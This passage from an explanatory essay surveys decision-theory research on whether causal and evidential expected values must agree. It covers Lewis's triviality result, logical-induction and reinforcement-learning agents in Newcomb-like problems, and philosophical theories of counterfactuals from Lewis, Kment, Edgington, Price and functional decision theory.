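Suppose the agent learns A. By the learning rule, its new probability for X is P(X|A). By Stalnaker's thesis, which still applies, this must equal its new probability for A given B. It is now certain of A, so that probability is 1. Suppose instead that it learns not-A. By the same reasoning, P(X|not A) equals its new probability for A given B, which is 0. Putting these two values into the equation gives

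P(X) = 1 · P(A) + 0 · P(not A) = P(A).

But before the agent learned anything, P(X) was equal to P(A|B), by the thesis. So P(A|B) = P(A), and B can never be evidence for or against A. In the card example, the probability of a heart given a red card, ½, would have to equal the prior probability of a heart, ¼. Philosophers call this a triviality result, because only an agent with trivial beliefs could satisfy the thesis.

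Demski concluded that Stalnaker's thesis is dead in philosophy, and that his own hope for a counterfactual version was "possibly deranged".

### Does the proof threaten the agreement requirement?

The agreement requirement looks similar to Stalnaker's thesis. If C(A|B) is a claim and B is an act, an agent can meet the requirement by making P(C(A|B)) equal P(A|B). But Lewis may have shown that this is impossible unless acts are no evidence about anything. Demski doesn't say how widely this concern applies, so the rest of the argument is inferred from the two results.

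For a single decision, there is no contradiction. Lewis applies the thesis to three states of belief, the agent's present one and the two it would reach by learning A or not-A. An agent making one choice needs the thesis to hold only for its present beliefs. Pruss, in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality*, proves that we can extend any set of probabilities to include a new conditional that satisfies the thesis whenever P(B) is positive and also satisfies several other plausible axioms.

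The difficulty arises when the agent learns something before choosing. Suppose again that the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent is evenly split between taking one box and taking both. Let X be the claim "if I took one box, the opaque box would be full". To meet the agreement requirement, the agent must give X a probability of 0.99, but it gives the opaque box only a 0.5 chance of being full. So at least 0.49 of its probability must lie on cases where X is true but the box is empty, which is possible because the agent takes both boxes in those cases.

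Suppose the agent looks inside the opaque box before choosing and sees that it is empty. By the standard learning rule, its probability for X becomes at least 0.49/0.5 = 0.98, so its counterfactual value for taking one box is at least 980,000. Its evidential value is 0, because it knows the box is empty. Before looking, it gave a probability of 0.005 to the box being empty and its taking one box, so after looking it still thinks it is 1% likely to take one box. The requirement therefore applies, and the agent violates it. *A misleading triviality argument* describes a proof by the philosopher Alan Hájek with the same structure, in which an agent may satisfy Stalnaker's thesis at first and violate it after a rational change of belief.

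If the agent were certain to take both boxes on seeing the empty one, the evidential value would be undefined and no rule would be violated. But an agent shouldn't have to be certain of its own act to have coherent beliefs.

A better answer is that people use the words "if I took one box" to ask two different questions. After the agent has taken both boxes and found the opaque one empty, it may well say, with 98% confidence, that the box would have been full if it had taken only that one. That claim is about how things stood before the predictor made his prediction. Hájek (2014) reports a similar view from Dorothy Edgington, who thinks that conditional probability governs every kind of "if", but that for counterfactuals it normally isn't the speaker's current probability. Demski likewise thinks that everyday counterfactuals are usually conditional probabilities from an earlier state of belief,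 or from the point of view of a reasonable outsider. Someone who says "if it had rained, we wouldn't have come" is going back to what she believed before she set out.

An agent looking at an empty box needs to know that it would get nothing by taking the box now. If it uses a separate counterfactual claim for each decision, tied to what it knows at the time, it can give "if I took one box now, the box would be full" a probability of 0 while keeping its 98% for the claim about the past. Lewis's proof doesn't apply, because X no longer means the same thing before and after the agent looks. But the agent then can't simply carry its counterfactual beliefs from one decision to the next, so it needs a further rule for forming new ones.

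Alternatively, the agent could keep one claim and revise it by a nonstandard rule. Fusco would allow this, and logical inductors don't have to follow the standard rule strictly. But a causal decision theorist who gives up the standard rule needs to say what replaces it.

Conditional contracts avoid the problem because nobody has to decide whether a counterfactual such as "if I took one box, it would be full" was true. If the agent takes both boxes, the seller refunds a contract on one-boxing. The contract can be worth 99 cents before the agent looks and nothing afterward. An agent that uses only contracts can't state the minimal rule, since it has no claim C(A|B). It doesn't need the rule, though, because whenever the agent does B, the contract pays according to whether A is true.

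## Can an agent learn counterfactuals that match its evidence?

Demski's restrictive theory, from *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, lets an agent begin with poor counterfactuals, as long as good feedback corrects them. If cdtₜ(a) and edtₜ(a) are the values after *t* rounds, the learning version of the agreement requirement says that for any act the agent keeps taking,

cdtₜ(a) − edtₜ(a) → 0 as *t* grows.

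### Errors that experience can expose

Like the logical induction criterion, Demski's 2018 rule against systematically correctable counterfactuals allows an agent to make mistakes, but not to repeat the same detectable mistake forever.

His example is an unfair game of matching pennies. The agent picks heads or tails, and the other player sees the choice before playing, so the agent always gets 0. According to the agent's counterfactuals, the side it didn't pick would have earned 1. Before it chooses, it can't tell which side it will pick, so it values each at about ½. Round after round, it expects ½ and gets 0. If the agent may also sit out for a payoff of ¼, a causal agent with these counterfactuals keeps playing, while an evidential agent sits out. (Demski's text has the evidential agent chasing the ½, which must be a slip.)

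Eisenstat calls this environment unfair and excludes it by assumption from a theorem about when an agent would envy another agent's acts. Demski instead blames the counterfactuals, since no move can win against an opponent who sees it first. He points out that Eisenstat's assumption holds whenever the two values are equal for every act the agent might take, though it can also hold when they aren't.

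The rule doesn't apply to acts the agent has stopped taking, so whether the two expected values converge depends on which acts the agent is willing to try.

### Deciding by logical induction

The simplest learner of this kind takes its values directly from a logical inductor. Demski's agent uses a bounded quantity as its utility, looks up the inductor's expectation of that quantity conditional on each act, and takes the act with the highest expectation. If traders in the inductor's market misjudge an act and the agent takes it, they lose money and the price becomes more accurate.

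But the traders lose nothing on acts the agent doesn't take. Suppose that, in the five-and-ten problem, one trader owns most of the market's money and bets that taking the $10 would earn nothing. The agent sees the low price and takes the $5. The bet applied only if the agent took the $10, so the trader gets his money back and can make the same bet again. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* calls this the futarchy hack, after a proposal to govern by betting markets. The refunds that let the logical hypothesis profit in the repeated Newcomb problem also protect this trader.

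If the agent is forced to explore, taking every act at least 1% of the time, the trader has to pay whenever it takes the $10. He eventually runs out of money, and the price of that act comes to reflect what happens when the agent explores.

Exploration is risky when one of the acts, like pressing Demski's button, destroys the world. An agent that presses such a button with probability 0.01 each round has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 rounds. Exploring less and less often doesn't solve this. If the agent explores independently with probability 1/*t* in round *t*, the probabilities add up to infinity, so it will still press the button eventually. If it explores with probability 1/*t*², the sum is finite, but the agent almost certainly stops exploring after finitely many trials and may never correct its error. So any schedule that guarantees endless evidence about every act also guarantees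 that the agent will press the button. According to *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), this kind of random exploration is irrational under Sunehag and Hutter's axioms for rational learners.

### Experiments that are worth their cost

Demski prefers exploration for the value of information, in which the agent tries an unpromising act only if it expects the knowledge to repay the cost. Suppose a familiar act pays 0.5 every round. An unfamiliar one has a 10% chance of paying 1 every round and otherwise pays nothing. The agent multiplies a reward *n* rounds away by γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1 that measures its patience. Staying with the familiar act is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). Trying the other act once and then keeping the better of the two is worth

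(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × γ × 0.5)/(1 − γ).

The experiment is worth more if γ exceeds about 0.89. A less patient agent never runs the experiment, so it never learns whether the unfamiliar act is better.

Now suppose the unfamiliar act may be a trap that, with probability *q*, leaves the agent unable to earn anything again. The chance of a harmless failure then falls from 90% to 90% − *q*. If *q* is 10% or more, the act is not worth trying, however patient the agent is. An agent that wrongly believes in the trap will therefore avoid the act, which is sensible given its beliefs, and will keep the false belief forever.

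This is why Demski conjectures convergence only for agents that are confident there are no traps and have γ close enough to 1. The conjecture has a weaker and a stronger version, and he has proved neither. The weaker version also requires the environment to actually be free of traps. The stronger version would show that belief in traps is the only thing that stops a patient agent from exploring enough. Both versions need good feedback about utility. For permissive causal decision theory, he expects to need a further assumption that excludes Newcomb-like problems, and he hopes the restrictive theory can do without it.

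*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) identifies traps as the main difficulty for learners whose actions affect later events. It proves that for any countable collection of "value-stable" environments, in which early mistakes don't rule out the best long-run results, a single policy achieves the best possible value in every one. The theorem supports Demski's emphasis on traps, but it doesn't show that an agent using his counterfactuals would find such a policy.

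### Appel's filter for bad hypotheses

Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor and raised the cosmic-ray objection to Demski's first betting scheme, proved a convergence result for another kind of learner. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* presents asymptotic decision theory as a successor to evidential choice with logical inductors and forced exploration. The agent has a list of hypotheses about its environment, each a program that takes an act and returns a utility. For each hypothesis, the agent finds the act with the highest predicted utility. It discards the hypotheses that don't fit its observations, picks the remaining one whose best act has the highest predicted utility, and takes that act.

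This can go wrong in the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose both drivers are the same program and always do the same thing. With illustrative numbers added to Appel's example, each driver gets 9 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 10.

According to an accurate hypothesis, the agent's act determines what both cars do, so swerving earns 9. A "delusion" hypothesis also puts a copy of the agent in the other car but treats the copy's choice as independent of the act the agent is considering. If the agent goes straight in a fraction *x* of rounds, this hypothesis predicts an average payoff of 10(1 − *x*) for going straight. Whenever *x* is below 0.1, that payoff is more than 9, so the agent follows the delusion more often. It ends up going straight in about a tenth of rounds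 and crashes each time it does, so it averages 8.1 instead of 9.

Observation doesn't rule out the delusion, because if we run the whole agent inside that hypothesis, its copy acts as the agent does and the predicted crashes match the real ones. The error appears only when we compare two values for going straight. The value is 9 if we insert the act by itself, but 0 if we insert the agent and condition on its going straight. Appel identifies this difference with Demski's gap between causal and evidential values.

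Appel proposes dropping a hypothesis unless this gap, multiplied by the probability that the agent follows the hypothesis, shrinks to zero. Here the product is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so the delusion is dropped. The product has the same form as P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|, which set the value of Demski's certificate. This rule also prevents the futarchy hack. When the agent almost never follows a hypothesis, the product is close to zero, so traders can't get the hypothesis dropped by betting against it.

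With this filter and a finite list of hypotheses, Appel proves that the agent's average shortfall, compared with always making the best response to the true environment, goes to zero. The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent's forecasts of its own utility become accurate on average.
- Its forecasts of what the best response to the true environment would earn also become accurate on average.
- The true hypothesis passes the test against observation.
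- The true hypothesis passes the agreement test.

The proof relies on a market in which no trader can make unlimited profits. If the agent kept following a hypothesis that clearly failed a test, a trader could make unlimited profits by betting against the hypothesis. So the agent soon follows only hypotheses that pass, and on average these yield the payoffs they predict. Since the agent picks the hypothesis that predicts the highest payoff, and the true hypothesis is always a candidate, the agent's average payoff is at least what the true hypothesis predicts.

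The fourth condition assumes the agreement that Demski wants to justify, so the theorem shows that agreement helps an agent learn but not that learning produces agreement. Appel argues in defence that in the known toy games where the true hypothesis fails the test, an equally accurate hypothesis, in which the agent's act influences the opponent, passes. The third condition is also hard to guarantee, and several steps of the proof fail if the list of hypotheses grows over time.

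### Keeping promises instead of estimating counterfactuals

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the problem of untaken acts by leaving out the rewards they would have brought. In each of a series of decisions, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also consults a set of hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a promised reward.

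The agent counts as rational if it meets two standards. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round *t* and rₜ its reward, the average of eₜ − rₜ must have a limit no higher than zero. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the action it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the sum of actual minus predicted reward over these tests falls without bound.

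An auction can produce such an agent. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision by promising a reward, and none can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays the amount it promised and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that exaggerate run out of wealth. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which adds up to infinity over time, so even one that has run out will be able to bid again. The total allowance paid per round shrinks toward zero, so the exaggerated bids it finances stop affecting the average. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

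A simplified Adversarial Offer illustrates the criterion. The first option always pays ½. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the first option could say that the second would have paid 1 every time. But whenever the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends the second option and predicts a payoff of 1, it receives 0. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts ½ is correct every time it is tested. The agent therefore learns to take the first option in nearly every round.

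For the same reason, Oesterheld and colleagues find that their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In the repeated version with boxes of $1 and $10, the physical hypothesis can predict $11 for taking both boxes when the agent usually takes one. A perfect predictor foresees each test of that prediction and leaves the large box empty, so the agent gets only $1. With Demski's lasting shares, the hypothesis survives because nobody can check its claim about the untaken act. With Oesterheld and colleagues' agents, the hypothesis earns nothing from that claim until the agent acts on it.

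This is the strongest result in favour of learned agreement, but it depends on repetition and on the agent aiming only at the reward in the current round, ignoring effects on later decisions. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for pressing a fatal button, the agent must test it to meet the criterion. The two standards also don't determine what an agent will do against another agent of the same kind. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for joint cooperation and 1 each for joint defection, two such agents can learn to cooperate almost always, or to earn barely more than 1 each. Either can happen without the agents continuing to overestimate what their acts will earn.

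### What ordinary reinforcement learners do

Most reinforcement learners estimate the average reward of each act and increasingly favour the one with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners where rewards depend both on the act the agent takes and on its policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each act.

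In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the small box is worth 5 and the large one, if filled, is worth 10. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills the large box with the same probability. One-boxing then earns 10*p* on average and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5. The learner sees that two-boxing earns 5 more whatever *p* is, so it drifts toward two-boxing and earns 5 per round instead of the 10 it would earn by always one-boxing. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner keeps exploring and its policy settles down, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes looks best given that policy.

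The learner's values are correct both causally and evidentially, because once the policy is given, the act is no further evidence about the prediction, as in Demski's theorem about mixed strategies. Bell and colleagues mention that if the predictor instead foresees each of the learner's random choices with a fixed accuracy, the problem is an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. The learner then comes to favour one-boxing because it has the higher average reward. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, had earlier found that unmodified algorithms reach the maximum-expected-utility solution to Newcomb's problem, which philosophers usually identify with one-boxing.

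Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, if Death knows only the man's probabilities, the one ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always favours one city, apart from occasional exploration, can't converge to that policy. Other learners randomise more smoothly and become less random over time. In a variant where being caught in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which makes each city worth about 6.7. In simulations, the smoother learners reliably found this policy if their randomness fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-act game, the Repellor Problem, in which even these learners almost surely never converge, because each change in their estimates changes the policy, which then changes the estimates again.

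### Learning when no hypothesis is true

The results so far mostly assume that the agent's hypotheses include a good description of its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't count on this. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set of probability distributions, and the agent values a policy at its lowest expected utility across the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe some features of the world correctly and leave the rest unspecified.

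Demski remarked that the conditions for infra-Bayesian learning were still wide open. In comments on his essay, Kosoy replied that she thought it rather clear that an absence of traps is enough. For example, if there are finitely many hypotheses and time is divided into episodes that don't affect one another, a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines can treat each hypothesis as a machine and learn which to follow. Demski didn't know how to express in her framework the question of whether causal and evidential decision theory agree. Kosoy suggested that one can regard the framework's hypotheses as joint beliefs about acts and observations, much as an evidential decision theorist would.

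She also doubted the foundation of Demski's approach, asking why it should matter that imaginary traders could exploit an agent if no traders in its environment could. She would derive standards for belief from how well the agent achieves its goals. Demski accepted that the reliance on imaginary traders was a weakness, but said that arguments from exploitation had led to many principles that are attractive for other reasons. He thought infra-Bayesian learners might well cross the troll's bridge by discarding hypotheses that stop them, but that this wouldn't show us what correct reasoning about the bridge looks like.

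In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version. In Newcomb's problem with boxes of $1 and $10, their agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the best policy. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the result shows that it can use a correct model of a predictor without testing whether it can learn one.

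Their experiment with dangerous slot machines does involve learning. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also sometimes costs the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case. Regret is the expected reward it loses compared with an agent that knows everything about its world:

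| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the heavy losses of a Bayesian agent that wrongly thinks its world is safe. In mostly safe worlds, its caution loses it about as much as pulling the worse machine 100 times would. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this loss. The catastrophes they consider are also milder than Demski's traps, because an agent that loses 1,000 can keep playing and learn from the loss.

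## Which theories of counterfactuals meet the requirement?

An agent can correct bad counterfactuals by experience only if it has some to begin with, so it needs an account of what "if I did *a*" means. The rival accounts differ mainly in which facts the agent should hold fixed while it imagines doing *a*. Suppose that those facts, together with the act, settle how much utility the agent gets, and let *z* range over the ways they might be. Then

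cdt(a) = Σ P(z) · U(a, z)

edt(a) = Σ P(z | Act = a) · U(a, z).

Causal and evidential expected values are equal if the act gives no evidence about the facts the agent holds fixed. They can also be equal when this condition fails, but the condition is a convenient test.

### Holding the contents of the box fixed

Gibbard and Harper's agent considers what would happen in the possible world that is most like the actual one except that the agent does *a*. Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that their formula works only if the agent is sure that each act would have one definite outcome. Lewis rejected that assumption because of coin tosses.

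Lewis's version uses an operation called imaging. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, uses the example of a Rolex to explain how imaging differs from conditioning. Conditioning reflects the fact that owning a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, while imaging reflects the fact that buying one makes you poorer. To condition on an act, the agent discards every possibility in which it doesn't do the act and scales up the probabilities of the rest. To image on an act, it moves the probability of each discarded possibility to the most similar one in which it does the act.

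In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what "similar" means. The next table starts with an agent who is equally likely to take one box or both and a predictor who is 99% reliable.

| Possibility | Probability at first | Conditioning on one box | Imaging, same contents | Imaging, same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
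| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lewis holds the contents of the box fixed, so he moves the 0.495 in the last row to "one box, empty" and gets the classical value of 500,000 for one-boxing. If he held fixed whether the predictor was right, he would move the 0.495 to "one box, full" and get 990,000. The test explains this difference, because the agent's choice is strong evidence about the contents, but the predictor is 99% likely to be right whichever choice the agent makes.

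Pearl's interventions also give 500,000. Fusco mentions that Pearl analyses imaging on *a* as conditioning on do(a). All three physical accounts pass the test in some versions of Newcomb's problem, such as the one where the player knows her own inclination as well as the predictor does.

Defenders of these accounts accept the mismatch elsewhere because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one. But Demski's bookmaker can profit from the mismatch.

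A physical theorist could avoid that cost by letting the past vary. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* gives an example from Frank Jackson. Fred stands at the edge of a high roof and then steps back. One onlooker says that if he had jumped, he would have died. Another knows that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so she says he would have lived. Philosophers call the second claim a backtracking counterfactual, because the speaker reasons back from the jump to what must have led to it. In Newcomb's problem, a backtracking agent thinks if it took one box, the predictor would have foreseen this. Lewis excluded such counterfactuals because they don't show what the act causes.

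### When a different act needs a different past

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the state of the universe yesterday together determine what the agent does today. To imagine a different act, the agent must therefore let the past or the laws differ. Lewis keeps nearly all of the past and allows a "small miracle", a minor violation of the actual laws shortly before the act. Cian Dorr and others keep the laws and let the past differ, perhaps only in microscopic ways.

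Arif Ahmed turned this choice into trouble for causal decision theory. In Kment's version of one of his examples, a woman who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or leave it down. Let D be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws, guaranteed that she would leave it down. Her payoffs are:

| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | 10 | −1 |
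| Leave it down | 1 | −10 |

She knows that D is true exactly if she leaves her arm down. So edt(raise) = −1 and edt(leave) = 1. But D concerns yesterday, so on Lewis's account she holds its probability *p* fixed and gets

cdt(raise) = 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

cdt(leave) = *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10.

Raising her arm looks better by 9 whatever *p* is, although she is certain it will lose her 1. Kment compares raising her arm to betting that you aren't making that very bet. The mismatch should be harder to defend as harmless here than in Newcomb's problem, because few people agree with causal decision theory about this case.

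Dorr's account gives the right answer in this case because it implies that the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently. But Kment rewords the bet so that D concerns yesterday's actual state combined with whatever laws hold. An agent who keeps the laws fixed then holds D fixed too and raises her arm, so each way of choosing the nearest world gives the wrong answer for at least one bet.

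Adam Elga generalised the problem into a dilemma, which Fusco sets out. Let L be a deterministic theory that the agent is confident is true, and let H be the claim that the past, given L, determines that she raises her hand. In the first problem, she raises her hand to bet on L and leaves it down to bet against L, for equal stakes. The second is a Newcomb problem, in which she gets a million if H is true and an extra thousand if she leaves her hand down. Causal decision theorists want to bet on L in the first problem and take the thousand in the second.

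Write C₁ for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and C₂ for her probabilities on the supposition that she doesn't. To prefer the bet on L, she needs C₁(L) to be greater than C₂(not L). To take the thousand however small it is compared with the million, she needs C₁(H) to be no greater than C₂(H). But if she raises her hand and L is true, H must be true, and if she leaves it down and H is true, L must be false. So

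C₁(L) ≤ C₁(H) ≤ C₂(H) ≤ C₂(not L),

which contradicts what she needs for the bet on L. An agent with evidential values raises her hand in both problems and avoids the contradiction, but she gives up the thousand.

Fusco replies that a causal agent's probabilities change while she deliberates, so she needn't bring the same ones to both choices. In Fusco's example, a woman thinks she is 75% likely to stay in Hoboken and 25% likely to go to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. Staying has a causal value of 7.5 and going 3.75, so she becomes more inclined to stay, which raises the causal value of staying further, until she is sure she will stay. In another problem, a predictor has paid her $20 if he expected her to stay, and she can collect a further $5 by going. In that case she decides to go, whatever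 she initially expects to do. She starts with the same probabilities in both problems and ends with different ones.

This explains how one agent can rationally choose differently in two problems, but shifting probabilities can't be the whole answer to Elga. If the agent holds the past fixed, C₁(H) equals C₂(H) whatever she expects to do, so the chain of inequalities already applies to the bet on L alone. Fusco also denies that a causal theorist must use causal rather than evidential supposition throughout the argument, and that denial seems to be the more important part of the answer.

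### Context, and facts the agent can't affect

McNamara blames a rigid idea of similarity instead. He borrows an example from Dorr, in which a philosopher named Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law and debates a critic who thinks the law has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had given Frank a glass of water, a small miracle would have occurred. The law would then have been false and Frank's career a mistake, which nobody watching the debate would accept.

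In McNamara's view, the conversation makes some question salient, and that question must have the same answer in the nearest world as in the actual world. At the debate, people are asking whether the law is true, so they hold the law fixed. An agent betting on a law can also hold it fixed and bet on what she believes. He says his theory also gives the intuitive answer in bets on the past, and he still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

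So McNamara's values don't meet the agreement requirement there, but his method could easily produce values that do. If the salient question were "Was the predictor right?", the agent would hold the predictor's accuracy fixed and value one-boxing at 990,000, as in the last column of the imaging table. McNamara needs a reason to exclude that question, and presumably it must come from causation, which he allows to influence similarity. Someone who agrees with Demski would reply that the bookmaker provides a reason to include it.

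Kment proposes that the agent hold fixed every fact that its decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. If the act isn't determined, the agent can do this for each option, and it gets the classical values. If the act is determined, no possible world combines those facts with an act the agent doesn't do. Kment therefore has the agent evaluate an option *a* on the assumption that *a* is compatible with the unaffected facts. Under determinism, this is the same as assuming that the agent does *a*, so the agent gets the evidential value.

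The overall value is a weighted average, with weights that depend on how likely the agent thinks it is that facts beyond its influence determine its act. In Newcomb's problem with the usual numbers, equal weights give 745,000 for one-boxing and 256,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher value whenever the weight on determinism exceeds about one in a thousand. Kment has to restrict the principle that an agent should take an option if it is better however the facts beyond its influence turn out.

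On this account, only an agent that is certain its act is determined automatically meets the agreement requirement. With equal weights, the value of one-boxing is still 245,000 below the evidential value, so the certificate for it is worth 122,500 to an evenly split agent before the choice. It is also odd that an agent's view of determinism should matter this much, since the predictor is right 99% of the time either way and the reason for its accuracy makes no difference to the bookmaker.

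### Accounts that always give evidential values

Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, holds that a counterfactual expresses a conditional probability, usually from an earlier point of view than the speaker's, and does not state a fact about a nearest world. She compares it to "Most As are Bs", which has no equivalent of the form "Most things are Xs". An agent that applied this view to an upcoming choice, from its present point of view, would apparently get evidential values.

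Edgington didn't want that result for decisions. She thinks a smoker whose gene causes both smoking and cancer should smoke, but she also thinks that Egan's Mary, who suspects that shooting is a sign of bad aim, shouldn't shoot. In 2011 she proposed that an agent should ask how likely it is, on the assumption that it does *a*, that *a* will bring about a given outcome. Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, writes this as

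Σ P(a → o | Act = a) · U(o),

where a → o means that *a* causally contributes to *o*. He argues that it always equals edt(a).

In his example, a long life is worth 10 and smoking adds 1, so the four outcomes are worth 0, 1, 10 and 11. Of those who smoke, 60% die early, compared with 20% of those who quit. If smoking causes the difference, smoking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. If instead a gene causes the early deaths and smoking is harmless, Edgington sets the probability of a short life *as a result of smoking* at zero and gets 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting. Mohajeri objects that the outcome in the formula is a short life *with the pleasure of smoking*. Smoking causes the pleasure, so it contributes to the whole outcome, and the values are still 5 and 8.

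The general proof has two steps. First, if the agent does *a* and *a* brings about *o*, then *o* happens, so P(a → o | Act = a) can't be greater than P(o | Act = a). Second, suppose we describe each outcome in enough detail to include something that *a* causes. Then whenever the agent does *a* and *o* happens, *a* has contributed to *o*, so P(a → o | Act = a) can't be smaller either, and the two probabilities are equal.

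A defender of Edgington could reject the second step, because it sounds strange to say that smoking brings about "an early death and some pleasure" when smoking does not contribute to the death. Mohajeri has another argument that doesn't need this step. The probabilities P(o | Act = a) add up to 1, and no causal weight can exceed the matching probability. If any weight were lower than its matching probability, the weights would add up to less than 1, and the formula would no longer give an average of the outcomes' values. That would be a serious defect, because adding the same amount to every utility could then change which act the agent prefers.

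Edgington's own calculation averages the values, but the result depends on which part of the outcome she asks about. If she asked whether smoking causes a *long* life, the same method would give smoking a value of 1 instead of 11, and if she asked whether quitting causes a *short* life, it would give quitting a value of 10 instead of 0. Mohajeri reports an email in which Edgington said that her weights weren't a proper way of averaging and that she hoped for one consistent with the rest of her paper.

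Narrowing the formula to what the act itself causes would create another problem. In an example from Kment, you can press a button that will make the world better, but if you don't, Mary will certainly press hers later, with the same effect. Pressing your button would cause the improvement, yet you gain nothing by pressing it, because the improvement will happen anyway.

Huw Price accepts that causal and evidential decision theory must agree on expected values, because of what causation is. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), he starts from Lewis's view that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing it would constrain a rational person's degrees of belief. Price proposes that, similarly, nothing deserves the name "causation" unless believing in it constrains the conditional probabilities that an evidential decision theorist uses.

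Price finds a tension in Lewis's work. Lewis allowed that someone with a reliable crystal ball could rationally ignore the chances. Suppose the ball reveals that a fair coin will land tails if you bet on heads, and heads if you bet on tails. Lewis's view of chance lets you believe this, and you would then expect to lose either bet. But Lewis was also a causal decision theorist, so he would have you evaluate each bet as if your choice made no difference to the coin. Price would say that the causal facts in such a case are strange, rather than that your bet is evidence of how the coin will land without affecting it. In Newcomb's problem, he takes one box when the predictor is closest to supernatural. In more realistic cases he sides with causal decision theorists, and he thinks evidential theorists should too.

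Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick. They can say that the interesting question remains under another name, since he hasn't shown that one-boxing changes, in the ordinary sense, what is in the box. But he can reasonably ask them why an agent should care about causal facts that don't affect what it expects to get.

Neither view helps at the troll's bridge. On Edgington's formula, as Mohajeri reads it, the counterfactual value is the conditional expectation described differently, so an agent that uses it won't cross. An agent that lets its causal beliefs follow its conditional probabilities, as Price suggests, will make the same mistake unless something else fixes those probabilities first.

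### Different outputs from the same program

A deterministic program adds an option to the determinism problem, because the truths of mathematics help fix its output, along with its code and the laws governing the machine. Supposing a different output means changing at least one of these three. Lewis's small miracle changes the laws, while functional decision theorists change the mathematics.

Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory already worked this way, with an agent that imagines choosing the result of the abstract computation it carries out. Functional decision theory gives evidential values when everything correlated with the act depends on the computation, and classical ones when the correlation has another source. Applying the accounts to the two standard cases, for an agent that is evenly split and knows nothing of its urges, gives:

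| Account | Newcomb: one box, both boxes | Lesion: smoke, abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | 990,000, 11,000 | −64, −26 |
| Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Pearl | 500,000, 501,000 | −40, −50 |
| Kment, if the act is surely determined | 990,000, 11,000 | −64, −26 |
| Edgington, on Mohajeri's reading | 990,000, 11,000 | −64, −26 |
| Functional decision theory | 990,000, 11,000 | −40, −50 |

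One of Schwarz's objections to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, published in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is that functional decision theorists don't really evaluate acts. They ask what would happen if functional decision theory recommended *a*, not what would happen if the agent did *a*. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1. By the ordinary rules of English, it is true that you would be ruined if you refused. A functional decision theorist refuses anyway, because people known to refuse rarely receive threats.

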